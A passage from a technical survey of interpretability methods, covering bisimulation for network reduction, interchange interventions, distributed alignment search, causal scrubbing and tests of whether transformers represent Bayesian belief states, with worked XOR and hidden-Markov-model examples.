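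Beckers leaves the proposal for future work, partly because of this problem and partly because of its other requirements. It needs a realistic deterministic low-level model, which may not exist, and a stable map between the levels, which nobody has defined for concepts such as "inflation" or "civil war". Determinism is less of an obstacle for neural networks, whose arithmetic is deterministic, but researchers often describe them with everyday concepts that are just as vague.

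Inversion distributions can also make a claim harder to refute. In the altered chain, w determines how B is realised as B1 or B2, so a researcher who chooses w after measuring the result can fit any probability of returning to A between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Merging the units of a neural network

Researchers have applied bisimulation directly to neural networks, mainly to make them smaller. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) groups the units in each layer rather than the states of the network. A grouping is a bisimulation if units in the same group have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Merging each group into one unit preserves the network's outputs, provided we don't merge any input or output units.

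In one of Prabhakar's examples, two units in the first hidden layer merge. One unit in the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 3, and another gives both a weight of 2. Both totals are 4, so the two next-layer units merge as well. Merged units always have the same value on ordinary runs, so if the first-layer units have value v, both next-layer units receive 4v.

Interventions on individual units can break this pattern. Suppose we set the two units in the first hidden layer to 2 and 1. One unit in the next layer then receives 1·2 + 3·1 = 5, and the other receives 2·2 + 2·1 = 6. The merged network cannot represent this difference. Prabhakar's theorem covers only states where the units in each group have equal values.

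The XOR network cannot be reduced in this way because its hidden units have different biases, 0 for h1 and −1 for h2, although they share the same activation function and incoming weights. Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, which allows biases and total weights to differ by up to δ and limits how far the outputs can change. With δ = 1, h1 and h2 can merge, and the merged unit contributes to z with weight 1 − 2 = −1. A ReLU unit's output is never negative, so z is never positive and the thresholded network returns 0 on every input. As with α in the previous section, anyone claiming approximate bisimulation has to state δ.

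Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, compare two feed-forward networks by calculating how far apart their outputs can be on the same inputs. They use this to compress networks with a known loss of precision and to speed up verification of the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for aircraft collision avoidance. Neither Xiang and Shao nor Prabhakar tests whether a network's internal steps match those of a proposed algorithm.

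Interpretability researchers have rarely used relation-based criteria. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines abstraction through a function from network states to algorithm states, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats implementation as a type of exact transformation. Even *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares interpretations of different networks, uses mappings between causal graphs.

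*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) draws an analogy with minimal automata, in which two beginnings of a string lead to the same state if every continuation gives the same result for both. For example, an automaton needs only two states to check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The paper suggests that language models may have similar states, distributed across many components and dependent on context.

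*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) uses bisimulation as a training target for networks that predict how an environment will change. It proves that the best possible solution groups histories into a bisimulation, provided the model is expressive enough to match the true distribution. The theorem does not show that a particular trained network has reached that solution, which would take a separate test.

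## Swapping activations between inputs as a working test

Most interpretability researchers test claims about a trained network's internal steps with interchange interventions, also known as activation patching. They run the network on one input (the base) while replacing part of its activation with the value it takes on another input (the source). The formal definitions require researchers to write down a state map and choose which numbers to write into a unit. Interchange interventions require neither, because the source input supplies both the number and its interpretation.

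### One swap, step by step

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with the task from the Stanford blog post, adding three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location in the network stores the sum of the first two. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). We run the network on the source and record the activation at the proposed location. Then we run it on the base, replace the activation there with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In the high-level model, the same swap replaces the partial sum 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

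Other hypotheses predict different outputs. If the location held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete sum, the output would be 15. If later layers did not use the location, the output would stay at 6.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. In the notation of the earlier sections,

IIA = P( output of L_i = output of H_ω(i) )

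where the interchange intervention i comes from some chosen distribution over bases and sources. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the high-level model. Researchers can also swap several variables at once, each from its own source. Geiger and colleagues do this in *Causal Abstraction* for a task with 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 swaps of a single variable and 531,441 swaps of two. For larger tasks, researchers have to sample.

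IIA checks only part of the consistency condition. Swaps use only activation values that real inputs produce, as in Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction. The OR/AND model therefore scores 100% on the thresholded XOR network, although setting h1 to 5 refuted it under the stricter definition. IIA also compares only outputs, whereas the consistency condition covers every high-level variable. Because IIA averages over pairs, a claim can score high despite a failure that would refute an exact abstraction.

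### A false claim that scores 69% or 98.8%

We have already refuted the claim that h1 alone stores the count C = a + b by setting h1 to 1 on the input (1, 1). To measure the claim's IIA, we replace h1 with its value from the source input and leave h2 at its base value. The count model predicts an output of 1 exactly when the source has C = 1. Each cell below gives the thresholded network's output, followed by the prediction.

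| | Source has C = 0 | Source has C = 1 | Source has C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base has C = 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 (wrong) |
| Base has C = 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 (wrong) |
| Base has C = 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 (wrong) | 0, 0 |

All the failures involve the input (1, 1), either as the source or as the base. If P1 and P2 are the probabilities that an input has C = 1 and C = 2, the share of failed swaps is

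P2·(1 − P2) + P2·P1

With uniform input bits, P1 is 1/2 and P2 is 1/4, so 5/16 of the swaps fail and IIA is 11/16, or about 69%. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, P2 is 0.01 and IIA rises to 98.8%. The network, the claim and the proposed location are the same in both cases, but most readers would take the first score as a refutation and the second as strong support.

To interpret either score, we also need to know what score a useless location would get. Swapping a unit that has no effect leaves the base output unchanged, and that output still matches the prediction whenever the base and source inputs have the same correct answer.

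| Probability that a bit is 1 | IIA for the count in h1 | IIA for a unit with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 88.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 70.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 96.1% |

Sampling more pairs from the same distribution would not correct the score. If each bit is 1 a tenth of the time, 64 random pairs have a 47% chance of containing no failures. Choosing pairs by their high-level values helps more. If the base and the source each have C = 0, 1 and 2 equally often, three of the nine combinations fail, so IIA is 67% no matter how rare the input (1, 1) is in practice.

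### Learning which direction to swap

A concept needn't have a unit of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes a AND b with two hidden units:

g1 = 0.94a − 0.34b

g2 = 0.34a + 0.94b

The output is true if the sum of the hidden units g1 and g2 exceeds 1.8. Suppose we claim that g1 stores a and g2 stores b. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping in g1 from the source should make the output true, but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The network gives the right answer on every input but fails this swap because its hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap one coordinate and then rotate the layer again, every swap agrees with the high-level model.

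In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it from examples. The researcher picks a layer, a high-level variable and a number of dimensions k, and keeps the network's weights fixed. A matrix R, whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors, defines the subspace to swap:

h = h_base + R(Rᵀ·h_source − Rᵀ·h_base)

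This replaces the base activation's component in the subspace with the source's component and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. For each training pair, the high-level model supplies the output that the swap should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the network's output after the swap as close as possible to that target. The researcher reports IIA on held-out pairs.

Later work reduces how much the researcher has to fix by hand. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable alignment map in place of the rotation. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) speeds up the search over layers and token positions. It compares how swaps at each location change the output with how swaps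 of each high-level variable should change it, and runs DAS only where the two patterns match. On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, this took about a twentieth as long as a full search and was nearly as accurate.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose we use DAS to look for the count in a single direction of the XOR network's hidden layer. The direction (1, −2) gives an IIA of 100% under every input distribution. The network computes its output score, z = h1 − 2·h2, from the component along this direction, so swapping that component always gives the base run the source's score and therefore the source's answer, as the count model predicts.

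But the direction does not store the count, because z is 0 both when C = 0 and when C = 2. It records only whether C equals 1. The count model treats 0 and 2 alike when it computes the output, so a test that compares only outputs can't reveal that the direction has lost the difference. (The swap can also produce impossible states. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), it sets the hidden units to 0.2 and −0.4, and a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number.)

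We ruled out the one-sided model because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a hidden state, but it can also get a perfect score. If we claim that the hidden layer as a whole stores the pair (L, R), each swap transfers the entire layer, so both the network and the model return the answer for the source input.

Erik Jenner and co-authors discuss this weakness in an Alignment Forum post that compares several tests of interpretability hypotheses. Interchange interventions don't compare intermediate values, because that would require the explicit state map they were designed to avoid. A high-level model can therefore contain invented steps, provided they make no difference to the output. If the network and the model both give the same answer for every input, the model can contain any steps at all. Jenner and co-authors mention a theorem by Geiger and colleagues that 100% IIA guarantees an abstraction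 when the high-level model has only one intermediate variable. The examples above show that this holds only if different values of the variable have different effects on the output. C = 0 and C = 2 have the same effect, as do the two one-sided states.

The post also describes a criterion that catches these errors, the locally consistent abstraction. It requires learning an explicit state map and checking each step of the high-level model against the corresponding step of the network. No map could recover C from the direction (1, −2), so the claim would fail at the first step. Learning the map takes extra work, and a poor search for it can lead researchers to reject a correct hypothesis.

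A similar ambiguity turned up in one of the first applications of DAS. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), and fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. Both reached 100% IIA for the expected intermediate steps. In the first network, the representation of "these two objects are equal" could not be split into representations of the objects. In the language model, what looked like a representation of whether "dog" implies "mammal" was actually separate representations of the two words. The perfect score therefore didn't show whether a layer had computed the relation or only represented the words needed to compute it.

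### The "interpretability illusion"

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a subspace swap can succeed at a location that the network doesn't use. For a swap along a direction to succeed, the activation along that direction must differ between the base and the source, and changing it must be able to affect the output. A direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts. The part that Makelov and colleagues call disconnected varies with the concept but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The part they call dormant could affect the output but normally stays constant.

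Suppose a layer has three units, r, d and m. On input x, which is 0 or 1, let r = x, d = x and m = 0, and let the output be r + 2m. The output depends on r but not on d, and m is 0 for both inputs. Now suppose we swap only the component of d and m along their diagonal, the direction in which both increase equally. With base 0 and source 1, the swap sets d and m to 1/2 each, so the output becomes 0 + 2·(1/2) = 1. With base 1 and source 0, m becomes −1/2 and the output is 0. The diagonal therefore scores 100% IIA for x, even though replacing both d and m with their full source values would leave the output unchanged.

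The swap carries variation from d into m, and m then affects the output through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues also describe the effect as a cancellation. Swapping along the other diagonal, where d rises as m falls, moves the output by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel when we swap both units fully.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in a task where a language model must work out which of two people receives something. DAS found a single direction in one MLP layer (a block of units that processes each token position separately) that seemed to encode the order of the names, even though earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a network when one part passes a feature to the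 other, because many combinations of an MLP layer's units have no effect on its output. The same mechanism could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing weights that don't seem to store it. They don't reject DAS altogether. In the same task, they used it to find a direction in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider swaps there less prone to the illusion.

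Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can also fit the technical description of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The XOR network supports the first objection. For the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the unit h1 combines a disconnected direction, (2, 1), with a dormant one, (1, −2). The activation along (2, 1) differs between the two inputs but has no effect on z, while the activation along (1, −2) determines z but is the same for both inputs. Swapping h1 from (1, 1) into (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, while swapping the whole layer leaves the output at 0. Yet h1 is an essential part of how the network computes XOR, since the output for (1, 1) is 0 because the contributions of h1 and h2 cancel.

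So we can't tell from the geometry of a swap whether its success is an illusion. We can distinguish these two examples by holding the activations at the swapped location constant while the input varies. In the three-unit layer, every output stays correct when we hold d constant and m at 0. When we hold h1 at 0, the XOR network gets (0, 1) and (1, 0) wrong. The evidence that the MLP layer contributed little to the name task resembles the first case, so we have reason to distrust the direction found there even though its swaps succeeded. This check can miss a location that has a backup elsewhere in the network, so unchanged outputs don't prove that the network doesn't use the location.

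### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also swaps activations. The researcher makes only the replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the researcher changes a high-level variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

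As Jenner and co-authors describe it, the procedure starts by copying shared parts of the network so that each route from input to output can receive its own input. The researcher then runs a base input through the high-level model, finds other inputs that give the same high-level values, and replaces activations in the network with the ones those inputs produce. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from random inputs. Finally, the researcher compares the network's average output, or more often its average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are), before and after the replacements.

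One hypothesis is that h1 alone stores the count. Inputs with the same count have the same h1, so h1 never changes, but h2 isn't part of the hypothesis and takes its value from a random input. With uniform bits, the thresholded output changes in 5/16 of the runs. The same share of interchange interventions fail, because both tests combine h1 from one input with h2 from an unrelated one. However, the average output only rises from 0.50 to 0.56, because some outputs change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0.

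Comparing averages can hide an error completely. In the probabilistic XOR network, suppose h1 represents O and h2 represents N. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) both have O = 1, so causal scrubbing may exchange their values of h1, which are 1 and 2. The average P(y = 1) then rises from 0.731 to 0.805 on (0, 1) and falls from 0.269 to 0.121 on (1, 1). Over all four inputs, the changes cancel exactly and the average stays at 0.5. The average loss, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, reveals the problem by falling from 0.313 to 0.225. Because the replacements make the network more confident in correct answers, anyone checking only for worse performance would miss the mismatch.

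A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing by treating every detail of the input as relevant at every step, because then no two inputs are interchangeable and scrubbing changes nothing. Such a hypothesis can still fail under interchange interventions, which change the high-level variables on purpose. But copying the shared parts lets causal scrubbing mix inputs in ways that ordinary swaps can't, so it can also detect failures that swaps miss. Jenner and co-authors conclude that every exact causal abstraction passes the interchange test, but that each practical method probably accepts some explanations that another rejects.

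### Swaps in language models

A researcher can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answer only in a setting where their intermediate values lead to different outputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* provides such a setting for Llama-3.1-8B, which answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama represents months in a circle, so it might move around the circle, which amounts to arithmetic modulo 12, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

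The researchers first used DAS at the last token of the question to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of either input succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer reached 100%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the subspace size with the best test result. The swaps show where the model combines its inputs, but they don't distinguish between the two algorithms, because both include this step.

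The decisive swaps moved activations from one task to another. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so testing whether the model distinguishes them requires a task such as addition, where the answers differ. The researchers swapped activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, which should produce 14 if the model uses ordinary addition. Across months questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It distinguished 9 from 21 and never answered with a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the swap produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Swaps from addition into the cyclic tasks gave the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time.

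This is strong evidence against the purely circular account, which does not distinguish 9 from 21. The evidence that ordinary addition is the whole mechanism is weaker, since a sizeable share of swaps did not produce the predicted sum. The researchers also traced the addition to 28 units in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, and found that the same units are used in all the tasks.

When IIA is well below 100%, the high-level model might be roughly right on all inputs, or exactly right on some and wrong on the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* explores the second possibility in GPT-2-small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, every informative model was partly accurate, and the one that added the first two numbers first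 did better than those that used other orders.

The researchers therefore assigned different inputs to different models, and gave the remaining inputs to a trivial model with no intermediate steps of interest. They call the share of inputs outside the trivial model the strength of the hypothesis. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single models covered at most half the inputs when every swap had to succeed, while two of the combined models covered 75% and 88%. When the researchers required an IIA of only 80%, every candidate covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not show which candidate was better. A weakness of the assignment is that the researchers chose it using the same swaps that measure its accuracy, so they could move an input that caused failures to another model.

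Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a check on new inputs. They connect two inputs whenever swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features. If the classifier works on new inputs, the boundary describes more than the failures already observed.

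Li and colleagues began with a GPT-2-small model fine-tuned to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where each of the three conditions is true half the time. At one location, the claim that the activation stored the final answer had an IIA of 0.78. But in nearly all the inputs in the well-explained group, o1 AND o2 was false, which makes the final answer equal to o3. The location was tracking o3, not the final answer. If the three conditions are independent, a location that stores only o3 should have an IIA of 0.81 for the final answer. As with the misplaced count, the high score came from inputs on which a false claim and a true one lead to the same prediction. By repeating the analysis, they recovered the intermediate step o1 AND o2 and ruled out the equivalent formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3).

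In another experiment, Gemma-2-2B had to recall an item from a list of ten groups, such as people and the drinks they poured. The hypothesis was that the model finds the item by its group's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with this, but the successes were concentrated in the first three groups and the last. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by position alone and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features.

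In their last experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city, separately from its country or time zone. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on new pairs. Sorting the cities produced an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no information about language would also score highly. They conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

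### A claim that failed: the carry in written-out addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether a language model that writes out its reasoning uses the carry from school addition. Dalton compared two published versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from different stages of training. The early version was trained on example answers, and the final version had also gone through reinforcement learning.

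Simple classifiers reading the model's activations at the end of the question identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would be right 57% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about the carry, but the model might not use it.

Dalton built pairs of four-digit problems that differed in the carry into one column. Changing that carry should alter only one digit of the answer. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs and used another 256 to choose the layer and position. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the early version and eight (12.5%) in the final one. The subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, and in the early version the swap disturbed other digits in more than a third of cases. Swapping activations directly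 over eight tokens, without a learned subspace, never produced the predicted answer.

This design avoids the inflated baseline of the XOR example. The swap should change the answer for every pair of inputs, so a location with no effect scores zero. The measure is also strict, because a single wrong digit counts as a failure.

The result refutes the claim that the learned subspaces hold a carry that the model uses the way the school method does. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that the model uses a carry somewhere. Dalton points out that the information could be spread over more tokens and layers or stored non-linearly, or that the model might not divide the calculation into these carries. The search may also have failed, since it reached only 3.1% and 9.4% accuracy on the pairs used for tuning. By contrast, Chang and colleagues could swap the carry accurately in a small recurrent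 network trained to add four-bit binary numbers. A carry can therefore be easy to locate when a network has one in a simple form, but no finite number of failed searches can show that a large language model has none.

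## Networks said to perform Bayesian inference

People who say that a network performs Bayesian inference may mean either of two claims. The first, the belief claim, is that the network computes a probability distribution. The high-level model is then deterministic, because its variables are beliefs that change by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. The second, the process claim, is that the network's activations, sorted into a few coarse states, move between those states with the same probabilities as some random process. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

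### Hidden states and beliefs about them

The usual test case is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a Markov chain whose states an observer can't see. Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a symbol, then stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. The symbol is either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B.

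An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees a 1 applies Bayes's rule:

P(A | 1) = (0.5 · 0.8) / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3) = 0.727

The source may then switch, so the belief in A for the next step is

0.727 · 0.9 + 0.273 · 0.1 = 0.682

and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.682 · 0.8 + 0.318 · 0.3 = 0.641.

In general, let η be the list of beliefs, one per hidden state. Let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The new beliefs are

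η′ = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

This rule is deterministic, so a belief of 0.5 followed by a 1 always becomes 0.682. The hidden state, however, switches by chance.

We can sort the observer's beliefs into two coarse states, according to whether A or B is more likely. After a single 1, the belief in A is 0.682, and a 0 would lower it to 0.404, which changes the coarse state. After two 1s, the belief is 0.781, and a 0 would lower it only to 0.504, which doesn't. The chance of leaving the coarse state is 0.359 after one 1 and zero after two, so the beliefs are not lumpable. The hidden state, by contrast, leaves A with probability 0.1 at every step. A perfect Bayesian predictor can therefore satisfy the belief claim and fail the process claim.

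The process claim also depends on the inputs. If we feed the observer nothing but 1s, the update rule still gives every belief correctly, but the coarse state never changes. A network with random weights can come close to satisfying the process claim while predicting nothing, if its activations encode the latest symbol and the symbols almost reveal the hidden states.

### When a machine's states count as beliefs

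Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, turn the belief claim into a formal criterion. An interpretation map ψ assigns each internal state of a machine a belief about a hidden variable. For a deterministic machine, updating a state's belief on an input by Bayes's rule must give the belief assigned to the next state. This is the consistency condition with ψ as the state map and inputs in place of interventions. The interpretation includes a model of how the hidden variable produces the inputs, and that model may be wrong about the world.

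Several interpretations can fit one machine. In one of their examples, the machine only counts how many inputs of +1 and −1 it has received, with both counts starting at 1. We can interpret it as estimating the unknown bias of a coin, or as deciding between two coins that give +1 with probability 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose it receives three +1s and one −1, so the counts are 4 and 2. Under the first interpretation, the next input is +1 with probability 4/6, or 0.667. Under the second, only the difference between the counts matters. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the 0.75 coin, so the next input is +1 with probability 0.70. Both interpretations obey Bayes's rule at every step, and the counts alone can't settle which is right, though they could be told apart if the machine also output predictions.

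The criterion also admits trivial interpretations that assign the same belief to every state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that treats beliefs as sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. Under this theorem, an observer can interpret a doorstop as having a model of its surroundings, but the doorstop has only one state, so its one belief never changes. They also distinguish "being a model" of a system, which means behaving like a coarse-grained version of it, from "having a model", which means having states that encode beliefs about it. The process claim and the belief claim differ in much the same way.

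### Belief-state geometry in transformers

Most current work on the belief claim starts from Shai, Marzen and colleagues' *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next symbol from an HMM. One HMM, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the projected activations.

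The fractal appeared gradually over training, and it was still there when the linear map was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A linear map therefore would not produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

The network might instead encode only the probabilities of the next symbol. A second source, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, makes it possible to test this. An observer of the source can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The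 representation was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. They note that infinitely many HMMs generate the same sequences, so even perfect predictions don't determine which hidden states produced the data. They expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal model.

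### Beliefs that can be decoded but not used

A linear map can recover a belief from activations that have no effect on the output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found this in the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They used three methods to find a plane in activation space, moved the activations within it to represent a new belief, and checked whether the next-symbol probabilities changed according to Bayes's rule.

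| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.00195 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 |

Ordinary least squares, which simply minimises decoding error, decoded the belief best and had virtually no effect on the output. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights. With n examples, the weight it gives to each principal direction of the activations is

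weight = (covariance with the belief) / (variance + λ/n)

Without the ridge penalty, regression can give a very large weight to a direction that hardly varies, even when its covariance with the beliefs is tiny. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10^−18 accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight. Testing on new data would not have exposed this problem, because the least-squares map still decoded held-out beliefs about ten times better than ridge regression.

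The successful interventions show that the network's output depends on something equivalent to the belief. They can't distinguish the belief from the next-symbol prediction, because in Mess3 each determines the other. They also don't test the update rule, because Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, on activations that no later position in the sequence uses.

Another rival explanation is that the network uses a lookup table for recent symbols. In the two-state example, after four 1s in a row, the correct probability of another 1 is between 0.698 and 0.725, whatever came earlier. A table with 16 entries, one for each string of four symbols, would therefore predict almost as well in that case as a belief based on the whole history.

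Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found evidence for this kind of rival. They gave 12 pre-trained language models sequences from 75 HMMs, and no single algorithm matched the models' predictions in every setting. They also ran interchange interventions on one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B. For a source with noisy symbols and slow switching, they could decode the correct belief in the earliest layers, but replacing the activation there did not produce the expected prediction. The replacement changed only one position, so later layers could still read the original sequence from the other positions. In OLMo-2-1B the replacements failed throughout.

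Among the learnable algorithms that Dai and colleagues compared, a predictor that uses only the last few symbols had the representation with the strongest effect. A one-layer transformer trained on a single HMM also had output weights close to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. They conclude that language models approximate the optimal predictions from a finite window and do not perform optimal step-by-step inference.

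### Intervening on a belief about a common cause

If a network has a belief about a hidden cause, changing that belief should change the predictions for all of the cause's effects. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested this in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. Each example in their data contains three symbols in random order. One symbol, the parent, records a fair coin toss as plus or minus. The other two, the children, each copy the parent's value with probability p and otherwise take the opposite value. The data covers three contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each context has its own six symbols.

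The correct inference is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of plus divided by the probability of minus. Each child adds or subtracts

λ = log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.8, a parent with one plus child is plus with probability 0.8. With two plus children, the probability rises to 0.941. A plus child and a minus child cancel, so the probability is 0.5.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Each network had one context in which it was never trained to predict the parent after both children. Measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the predictions for these held-out cases were about ten times further from the Bayesian ones than the average over all cases, but much closer than a random baseline. Pure lookup is therefore a poor explanation, because a network that had only memorised answers would have none for these cases.

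The mechanism was similar in all the networks. A single attention layer, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14, roughly averages the vectors for the two symbols. Along one direction, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the belief coordinate, the result is positive, negative or close to zero. This value shows the direction of the evidence but not whether it came from one child or two. The final normalisation step adds that information by dividing the activations by their overall size. That size is smaller after two agreeing children than after one, so the belief comes out stronger.

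In the held-out context the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the log-odds after two agreeing children fell short of 2λ, so the network doesn't perform exact Bayesian inference there even without an intervention. The network also combines the two symbols in one step instead of revising a belief from the first child when it reads the second. Both procedures should give the same answer because the parent never changes, but the finding supports a claim about the resulting belief, not about sequential updating.

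For the intervention, Mohammadpour and Franke added multiples of one unit of belief along the belief coordinate and read off the network's log-odds for the parent and for the child it had not yet seen, the sibling. Bayes's rule ties the two together:

2·P(sibling is plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) · (2·P(parent is plus) − 1)

For p = 0.8, raising the parent's probability from 0.8 to 0.941 should raise the sibling's from 0.68 to 0.765, and even certainty about the parent should raise it only to 0.8. The test used the equivalent equation in log-odds:

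tanh(Λ_sibling / 2) = (2p − 1) · tanh(Λ_parent / 2)

Across 135 combinations of network and context, one unit of belief shifted the parent's log-odds by slightly less than λ after one child. After two children, the shift was larger by about the factor that the normalisation step predicts. The sibling's log-odds followed the Bayesian curve, most closely when p was 0.9.

This counts against the network computing its predictions for the parent and the sibling separately, since changing one need not then change the other. It also counts against the direction favouring every plus symbol equally, since the sibling's log-odds would then move as far as the parent's. A third explanation, closer to Bayes's rule, is that both log-odds are proportional to the belief coordinate, which is how Mohammadpour and Franke summarise the mechanism. For p = 0.8, this would give the sibling a probability of 0.819,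 where Bayes's rule gives 0.765, so only fairly large interventions can distinguish the two.

The test also compares the parent's and the sibling's probabilities separately, without checking how often each combination of values occurs. It can't establish that the network represents the parent as a cause, because the three symbols would have the same joint distribution if one child influenced the parent and the parent influenced the other child as if the parent influenced both. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their setup can't recover the parent's exact causal role.

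### Testing discrete states against a known process

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests the process claim. It uses three versions of a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. The versions have the same transition probabilities but differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. For example, one state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard version. X trained five two-layer transformers on data from each version, stopping when a network's loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the exact Bayesian predictor's (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

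A clustering algorithm then sorted the activations into four groups, and X used labelled data to match each group with a hidden state. With the groups fixed, X counted the transitions between them on new sequences and measured their KL divergence from the true transition probabilities, averaged over the four states, with 0 being a perfect match.

| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
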